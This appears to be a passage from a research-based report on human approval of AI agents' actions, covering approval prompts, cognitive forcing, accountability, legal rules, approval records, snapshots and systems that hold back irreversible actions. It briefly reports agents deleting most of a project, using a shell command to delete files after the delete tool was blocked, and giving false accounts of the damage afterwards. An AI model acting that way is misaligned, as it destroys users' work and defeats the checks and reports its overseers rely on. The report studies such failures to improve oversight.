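This alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up in larger studies, a single success is enough to make reviewers trust the agent again, and agents now succeed at most of what people ask them to do.

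## What delay and effort achieve by themselves

Even a reviewer who trusts the agent completely needs a moment to click "yes", and the agent can't act until they do. Even if nobody examines the request, this pause can limit how fast the agent acts, give people time to reconsider or stop the work, and make some requests not worth the effort.

### A limit on speed

If a person takes 15 seconds to answer each prompt, the agent can take at most 240 approved actions an hour. Without prompts, an agent that needs two seconds per action could take 1,800. Suppose the sales manager's agent starts sending customers the wrong invoice, and the first complaint arrives ten minutes later. With prompts, at most 40 wrong invoices have gone out, compared with 300 without.

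The limit on approvals per hour rises as people respond faster. In the dialog experiment by Busse and colleagues, the median response to the twentieth dialog took two seconds, which would allow 1,800 approvals an hour. At 1.2 seconds per claim, Cigna's doctors could have signed 3,000 an hour.

Limiting the number of actions also doesn't limit how much harm each one can do. Deleting 4,200 customer records takes one command and therefore one approval, and so does running a script that emails all 4,200 customers. To limit the harm, a company would have to cap the number of records changed or messages sent. Software can enforce such a cap without a person, and the cap doesn't loosen as approvers get faster with practice.

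### Time for second thoughts

A wait helps only if something happens during it, such as the manager remembering the long contracts or a colleague stopping the action. Someone busy with another job may spend the wait thinking about that job. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a brain-scanning study in which messages that interrupted a task competed with it for attention, and people tended to disregard them. People disregarded the same warning much less often when it appeared at a quieter moment. A prompt between two tasks may therefore achieve more than an equally long one in the middle of a task.

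### An obstacle and a click in two hospital trials

The clearest evidence about effort comes from two randomised trials that Brian Strom and colleagues began in August 2006 at University of Pennsylvania hospitals. One tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocked a clinician's order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed it.

The alert concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause severe bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard stop or to the usual practice, which Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes as an intervention by a pharmacist. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, 342 of which triggered alerts. The desired response, defined as not reordering the drug within ten minutes, followed 111 of 194 alerts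 in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

At the control group's rate, only about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the hard stop changed roughly 85 orders. But four patients in the hard-stop group waited for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine said none of them came to harm, but the university's review board ended the trial after six months. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that leaving other patients without it would be unethical.

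The warning made the combination harder to order even for patients who needed it, such as some people with HIV. The main measure didn't separate these cases either, because it would have counted a doctor's decision to give up on a necessary drug as a desired response. It also recorded only what clinicians ordered, so it couldn't show whether fewer patients bled. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that the hospitals abandoned the warning and kept the pharmacist's phone call, even though the warning had prevented far more of the dangerous combinations.

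*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports the companion trial, which randomised 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about warfarin and a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group got a standard passive alert, and the other got an alert that required a response. To override the second alert, prescribers had to pause and enter a reason, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*. The table shows how often clinicians in each trial gave the desired response.

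| New alert | Control group | Group with the new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 13.5% | 57.2% |
| Required response | 28% | 25% |

Requiring a response made no detectable difference. The confidence interval included a modest benefit, but not one close to the effect of the nearly hard stop. Entering a reason takes little effort, and one of the junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues admitted that people pick whatever reason seems plausible.

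The two trials used different drugs and control groups, so they don't directly compare a click with an obstacle. Strom described the antibiotic combination as one of the very few interactions shown to matter, so clinicians may have been more willing to reconsider it. However, the control group in that trial gave the desired response only 13.5% of the time, so the danger alone can't explain the result. Bell and colleagues found that interruptive alerts were the only kind with support from randomised trials, but the companion trial suggests that an interruption people can easily dismiss may add nothing.

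An "allow" button on an approval prompt is much closer to the required response than to the nearly hard stop. The Philadelphia doctors also had to do extra work themselves to get a drug they wanted, which gave them a reason to choose another. An agent can generate a hundred requests with almost no effort, while the person answering them does all the work. Making approval harder may therefore reduce how many requests people approve without reducing how many the agent makes.

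### Effort that makes people think

The nearly hard stop was deliberately tedious. A designer can instead require effort that helps people reason about the decision, for example by making them give their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs are used for the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early experiment with AI. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it missed the main source of carbohydrates. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they either answered before seeing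 the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with forcing. Forcing also raised how often they found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Without AI, people got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

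Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). The averages imply that people with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%), which would have cancelled most of the benefit when the AI was wrong.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a plain wait may help about as much as having people answer first. But participants waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, when they could still form their own opinion. A countdown on an approval prompt would start after the person had seen the agent's command, so it might not have the same effect.

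When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded 49 recruits who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. The results are therefore weak evidence about the least attentive people, who may be the most likely to approve without reading.

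Later experiments have had mixed results. In 2025, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting short texts. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that showing the complete solution worked even better. They also cite a 2026 experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

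In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked "what if" questions, but none of the three groups given questions differed significantly from the group given none.

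The abstract recommends questions about assumptions, but after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the paper estimates that those questions roughly halved the odds of an accurate review compared with no questions. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so it is weak support for adding such questions to an agent's plans. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though the group that received them accepted the most faulty work.

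Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing on 150 people who used a manipulative chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings, 53.7% with a timely warning, and 63.0% when the warning also required a written response. The last figure was not significantly different from either of the others. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to require one.

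The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A well-timed interruption may therefore help people who can't say what is wrong. However, the warnings appeared when a detector had found a reason for concern, so the study didn't test delay alone.

### How people escape friction

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who thinks that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate added delay and effort, but that users elsewhere typically abandon systems that impose them. Users of coding agents can remove these demands without abandoning the system.

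According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By then, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The 62% combines two very different choices. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" for a harmless test command removes a useless prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that bypassing all the checks also removes the automated reviewer. Some people also give up prompts for reasons other than fatigue. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions.

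People may remove a protection for one job and forget to restore it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who switched off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Frequent prompts can therefore leave people with less protection than a few would. As a rough model,

share of harmful actions stopped = *k* × *s* × *c*,

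where *k* is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt, *s* is the share of sessions with prompts switched on, and *c* is the catch rate.

Suppose a company requires approval before every action, but prompts are turned off in a quarter of sessions, as in Claude Code. If people catch 5% of the harmful requests they see, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, the company stops 0.75 × 0.05, or about 4%, of harmful actions. Now suppose it requires approval only for riskier actions, which include 60% of the harmful ones. If prompts stay on in 95% of sessions and people catch 17% of harmful requests, as the testers did early in a session, the company stops 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.17, or about 10%.

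The improvement depends on people reading more carefully when they see fewer prompts, and the people in Yan's experiment with standing rules didn't. If the catch rate stayed at 5%, the selective prompts would stop only about 3% of harmful actions, slightly fewer than before.

A company can also reduce approval prompts by running commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks they can reach. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, and it can block legitimate commands. Many coding agents then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

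### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause delays harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Let *b* be the share of requests that are harmful, *q* the share of those that the pause alone would prevent, *H* the cost of a harmful action and *d* the cost of each delay. The pause is worthwhile if

*b* × *q* × *H* > *d*.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, the pause prevents a tenth of the harmful ones, and a developer's time costs $100 an hour. A 15-second prompt then costs about 42 cents, so it pays for itself only if a harmful action would cost more than about $4,200. If the developer sits idle for ten minutes, the threshold rises to about $167,000. It falls if the developer and the agent can both work on something else in the meantime.

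The sales manager's old accounts have been in the database for years, so waiting until tomorrow to delete them would do almost no harm. The Philadelphia patients needed their drugs promptly, so even an obstacle that could be bypassed risked causing a harmful delay, whether or not it did. Delay could be similarly harmful when an agent is trying to shut out an intruder.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. Harvard's engineering school describes a later system that shows the AI's full recommendation, gives a partial explanation or withholds the answer, depending on the person and how confident the AI is.

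A rare obstacle still achieves little if people can get past it by reflex. There are a few actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer never approves, but a user can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut and approve them manually. A company that wanted a real obstacle could require the user to get a temporary credential from a colleague, as long as someone is available to issue one in an emergency.

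## Whether approval makes someone answerable

A colleague who issues a temporary credential also takes responsibility for what the agent does with it. Some companies want approval steps mainly so that somebody answers for the result. But "accountability" can mean that there is a record of who approved what, that others can blame or sue the approver, or that the approver takes more care because they will have to explain the decision.

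Suppose the sales manager approves the deletion of 4,200 accounts, and a customer complains because one of them was theirs and they had paid for support until 2028. The log has a record of the manager clicking "yes" at 2:14 pm, which any approval step can produce if the software saves the answers. The company may discipline the manager, although the customer would normally sue the company rather than its employee. But neither the log nor the reprimand is evidence that the manager read the request more carefully because somebody might ask about it later.

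### Whether people take more care when they must answer

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability changes how people use an automated aid. Some participants knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They were less likely than the others to miss problems that the aid hadn't reported, and less likely to follow its advice when better information contradicted it.

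The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check more often.

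Later experiments are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, pointed out that a researcher had been present as an authority figure in earlier experiments, while most people who supervise automation work unwatched. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner; half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and earned different scores, but they didn't differ significantly in their combined score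 with the partner or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The second group may simply have tried less hard. Wilkins also noted that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for someone who answers prompts every day for months.

The research on accountability between people is much larger. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed it in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning rather than a particular outcome.

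Approval prompts rarely meet these conditions. A developer usually knows that the boss wants finished work. Nobody asks about an approval until it has caused trouble, and by then the developer has already made the decision and has a reason to defend it. A company could come closer to meeting the conditions by having an experienced engineer pick a few approvals at random each week and ask the developer to explain them, even if they turned out well. The developer would have to know about these reviews in advance.

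Accountability can also push people towards the wrong answer. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said accountability "virtually always influences" decisions, but not always for the better.

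The effect of accountability probably depends on which mistakes have consequences. A developer held responsible only for damage has a reason to refuse harmless requests, while one held responsible only for delays has a reason to approve everything. Some American agencies require staff who override an algorithm to justify the decision in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Staff who agree with the algorithm don't have to do either, so this kind of accountability discourages overriding it.

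### Blame without control

The person closest to an accident can get the blame whether or not they could have prevented it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission recommended better control-room design but also wrote that "except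 for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

The operators made the accident worse, but the display hid the fact they most needed. A manager who sees the words "Remove inactive customers" but not the paid contracts is in a similar position.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Someone in a moral crumple zone may therefore have done something wrong, but Elish worries that their mistake can draw attention away from others who had at least as much control.

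*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that laws requiring oversight can shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it. Green examined 41 laws, bills and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. According to the research Green reviews, people can't reliably provide any of these forms of oversight, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Requiring oversight may therefore make officials comfortable with a flawed system without making it safer.

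Green illustrates this with a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where a facial recognition system had matched the wrong man. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

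Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which people find hard to judge. Some agent actions are easier to judge, and Yan's participants blocked most of the unwanted ones when they approved each action separately. Human review can therefore be useful, but its value varies too much to take for granted. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using an algorithm.

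Removing the approver wouldn't necessarily assign blame correctly, either. If nobody approved the deletion, the company could blame the agent, the agent's developer could blame the company's settings, and the customer might find that no one has to explain what happened. A named approver prevents this, and it is fair to hold that person responsible for the decision if they had the information and time that Crootof and colleagues ask for and could have refused without being punished or routinely overruled.

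The approver's responsibility should also have limits. A manager who approves a clearly worded request to delete paying customers' accounts should answer for it, but the company should answer if the prompt was vague or if it sent the manager 200 prompts that day. When agents from several organisations work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating them keep oversight coherent across the chain of agents.

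### What a real power to refuse requires

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that pause buttons and approval prompts often give people responsibility without the means to exercise it. To intervene in time, a person has to understand the agent's limits, see enough of what it is doing and be able to redirect it. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest its output. Those people would also need time, training and knowledge of the subject.

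They base this partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them, and by luck its answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. An approver who saw only the answer would have had no reason to refuse it, even with full authority to do so.

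This laboratory existed to find agents' mistakes, so the fieldwork shows how difficult review can be even for specialists. It is weaker evidence about who takes the blame in an ordinary company, and it doesn't test whether the powers Passi and Singh recommend would improve decisions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even capable approvers who rely on agents lose the skills they need to supervise them, so "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence includes studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking, a small body of brain research on people writing essays with AI, and developers' own accounts of losing focus.

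Much of this evidence concerns people using AI for their own work rather than approving an agent's actions, so it makes a decline in approvers' skills plausible but not certain. If their skills do decline, a company can't assume that an approver who was qualified when appointed will remain qualified. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having approvers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

They also recommend choosing an approver who doesn't benefit from approving. This would change how most people use coding agents, because the developer who answers the prompts usually wants the task finished. An independent approver would have less reason to approve requests without checking them, but would often know less about the task, and the developer would have to wait for them. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a change to a live database than for a test script.

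### What the law asks for

For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, the EU's AI Act requires more than a record of who approved a decision. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that overseers can interpret the output, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to trust the output too much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

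For systems that identify people remotely, such as by facial recognition, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The nurses in Sydney almost never carried out this kind of independent check.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't cure automation bias, and neither does being aware of it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but describes as doubtful the Act's assumptions about human judgment and overseers' access to information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may act too fast for anyone to oversee and some of their actions can't be reversed.

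Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the timetable in force before planning around these dates.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. European guidance tries to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator says that rubber-stamping doesn't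 count. Britain has since written a test of "meaningful human involvement" into its law.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored someone whom a lender then refused a loan, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but a court might reason similarly about a manager who approves whatever an agent recommends.

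The Commission's November 2025 proposals would also change Article 22 to let companies fully automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it.

A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green lists it among policies that require reviewers to have the competence and authority to override the system, but found that such policies give no standard for deciding whether a particular review was meaningful.

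Under some European guidance, a decision counts as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the system too often. This is a poor test, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would agree almost every time, and a reviewer who needed to look independent could refuse harmless requests. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes a related argument by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who think the law's division between automated and human decisions is too simple because a person may formally make the final decision while relying heavily on the machine.

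Most approvals of agents' actions, such as permission to run a test script, fall outside all of these rules, so the company has to decide what would count as evidence of a review.

### What an approval record should hold

An "accept" in a log doesn't by itself show that anyone reviewed the request. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, but their signatures didn't show whether they had reviewed the claims. To judge whether a review took place, an auditor needs to know what the approver saw and what they could have done about it.

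| What to record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The prompt exactly as it appeared | Whether it showed a reason to refuse |
| The exact action approved, and the action that ran | Whether the agent did what the person allowed |
| When the prompt appeared on screen, and when the person answered | Whether they had time to read it |
| Any files or comparisons the person opened | Whether they looked beyond the summary |
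| The person's role, and what followed earlier refusals | Whether they could really say no |
| Any standing rule that applied, and who wrote it | Whether anyone looked at this request at all |

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* covers part of this list. It tells companies to log the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision and its reasons, and the notification and response times. It also recommends that, before the reviewer receives the request, companies store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences.

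Those times can mislead an auditor. If a manager receives a notification at 9:00, opens it at 9:40 and clicks "yes" two seconds later, the review would look 40 minutes long in the log. The software should therefore start timing when the request appears on the manager's screen. Even then, a long time on screen wouldn't prove that the manager had read the request.

A record can also contain information that the approver never read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the log shows that someone approved the answer after 15 seconds, attaching all 90 messages makes the record longer without making the review better. An auditor should check what was on the screen and which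 messages the approver opened.

Written reasons can be as empty as the ones that junior doctors pick to dismiss alerts, and an approver may misremember what they saw. When the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues explained their decisions, they tended to recall warning signs that they had expected but that had never appeared. A reason is more useful if the approver gives it when deciding and makes a specific claim that an auditor can check, such as "no deleted account has a live contract".

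An auditor could check whether approvers can really refuse by looking at what happened after some refusals. If the agent carried out a refused deletion another way, or a supervisor overruled every objection, the approvers had only formal authority. If there are no refusals, the auditor could ask approvers what they think would happen if they said no.

Detailed records also have a downside for reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers speed up, disagree less often or stop asking for more information, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use it to judge performance. Once reviewers know that the company measures their reading time, some will leave prompts open longer without reading them. The company could reduce that temptation by using the data to fix prompts and workloads rather than to rank reviewers.

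Companies may also use approval records to decide how much freedom an agent gets. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. If a company counts approvals as proof of reliability, an agent will get more freedom when its approvers are careless. The company can avoid this by checking a sample of approved actions and judging reliability by their results instead of by the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar problem in training, where an agent rewarded for approvals might learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

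## Keeping actions reversible

Checking an agent's results afterwards helps most when somebody can still repair the damage. A reviewer can restore a file the agent overwrote by mistake if a copy exists, but can only apologise to customers the agent emailed by mistake.

### What a mistake costs with and without an undo

A reversible mistake costs the time it takes to notice and repair it, while an irreversible one costs the full harm. Many mistakes fall in between, because a backup is useless if nobody notices the problem until it has expired. Let *r* be the share of mistakes that somebody notices and reverses in time, *K* the cost of finding and repairing one of these, and *H* the full harm. Then

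average cost of a mistake = *r* × *K* + (1 − *r*) × *H*.

Asking first prevents only the mistakes that the reviewer catches. If *b* is the base rate and *c* the catch rate, then, before subtracting the cost of the prompt itself,

value of asking first = *b* × *c* × average cost of a mistake.

Suppose an agent overwrites files, and one overwrite in 100 destroys 16 hours of somebody's work, worth $1,600. A person approving each overwrite catches half of these mistakes. If nobody keeps a copy, *r* is zero, and the approval step saves an average of $8 per overwrite.

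Now suppose the software saves a copy of the file, called a snapshot, before each overwrite. Restoring the file costs $10 of somebody's time, and people notice 95% of the mistakes before the snapshot expires. The average mistake now costs about $90, and asking first saves only 45 cents per overwrite.

The snapshot alone saves about $15 per overwrite, nearly twice as much as the prompt, and nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. Most of the remaining cost comes from the 5% of mistakes that people notice too late. Keeping snapshots longer would therefore help more than making them quicker to restore.

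### Which actions are reversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If an action does not meet these conditions, a further action may still compensate for it at a known cost.

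| Action | Possible remedy | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has a backup | Undo | Whether the backup is complete and recent |
| Book a hotel | Compensate | The cancellation fee and deadline |
| Pay an invoice | Compensate | Whether the recipient will return the money |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Neither | Whether another copy really doesn't exist |
| Send an email | Neither | The recipients and the text, before it leaves |
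| Disclose customer data | Neither | Whether the recipient should have it |

A company can correct a mistaken email or change a leaked password, but it can't undo what others have already learned or done as a result.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 333 of them, such as tools for reading or searching, change nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 as irreversible and 31 as fully restorable. These classifications are drafts and don't show how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter.

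Whether an action can be undone also depends on the surrounding software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered it from a rich text editor. A rule that treats "close tab" as harmless would therefore be right only on some computers.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs from existing benchmarks. A rule that required approval before every change would have produced 1,895 prompts, and their reversibility rule 1,904. Their rule also treated some web visits as possible leaks, but counting these as ordinary reading would have lowered its total only to 1,891. The rule can skip a prompt only if a change can be undone, and few changes in these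 runs seem to have been reversible. To reduce prompts, a company would have to make more of its agents' actions reversible.

### How agents lose files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% involved permanent loss, such as personal documents with no backup. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so permanent loss is probably less common in everyday use than in these reports.

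Where the report made clear when the user noticed the harm, most noticed immediately, 10% noticed only later, and 8% were still unaware. Users could not rely on agents to warn them. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

Automatic approvals and uninformative prompts played a part in only 105 of the 290 reports. In the other 185, the researchers traced the problem to the model, the software around it, or both. For example, when the software blocked an agent's built-in tool for deleting files, the agent could often use a shell command to delete them.

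### Working on a copy

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem (the software that stores and finds a computer's files) designed for agents. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS puts any changes in a holding area, leaving the original files as they were.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed.
3. If the agent sees a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
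4. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Discarding changes doesn't help if the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't already allowed or blocked.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-checking program deleted source files. Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, and the damage in the other 3 stayed in the holding area, where a user could reject it. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with YoloFS (99%) and without it (98%), and the average number of prompts per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS.

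The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. A program answered the prompts instead of people. In the three tasks left for the user, the agent had seen the damage and considered it normal. In one, an installation script had replaced the project's settings, and the agent called the new ones "safe and expected". A user who starts from the agent's explanation might commit them.

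Restoring a snapshot can also destroy work that somebody did after the agent's mistake. Suppose an agent damages one paragraph of a report at 10:00 and a colleague improves another at 11:00. If the manager restores the 9:59 version at noon, the colleague's work is lost. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged, so a person would have to decide.

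### Holding actions back

Software can delay an email before sending it but can't hold it back afterward. Some email programs wait a few seconds after the user clicks "send" so the user can cancel. A company could similarly hold an agent's messages for an hour. This helps only if someone notices a mistake within the hour, and it also delays urgent messages.

Software can delay an action that can't be undone until the rest of the task has succeeded, rather than for a fixed time. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The paper's system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It reports to the agent that the email is queued, but sends it only when the bookings are final. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other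 reservations and discards the email.

Researchers tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because another step had failed or the information was out of date.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Hold the email until the task is final | 0 |
| Restore the agent's saved state and retry | 200 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but misclassify the email | 300 |
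| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails used for comparison. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid email after the researchers adapted them to the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding the message rather than from anything unique to Atomix.

Restoring the agent's saved state did badly because it doesn't unsend an email, and the restored agent may send it again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly argues that software can always roll back an agent's memory but only some of its effects on the outside world.

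Atomix withholds an email when something else in the task fails, so it would still send a badly judged email if every step succeeded. If the sales manager's agent closed 4,200 accounts without an error, Atomix would release the 4,200 emails announcing the closures. Mohammadi and colleagues leave judgements about content to a separate check. They also warn that if a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may go through before the second fails.

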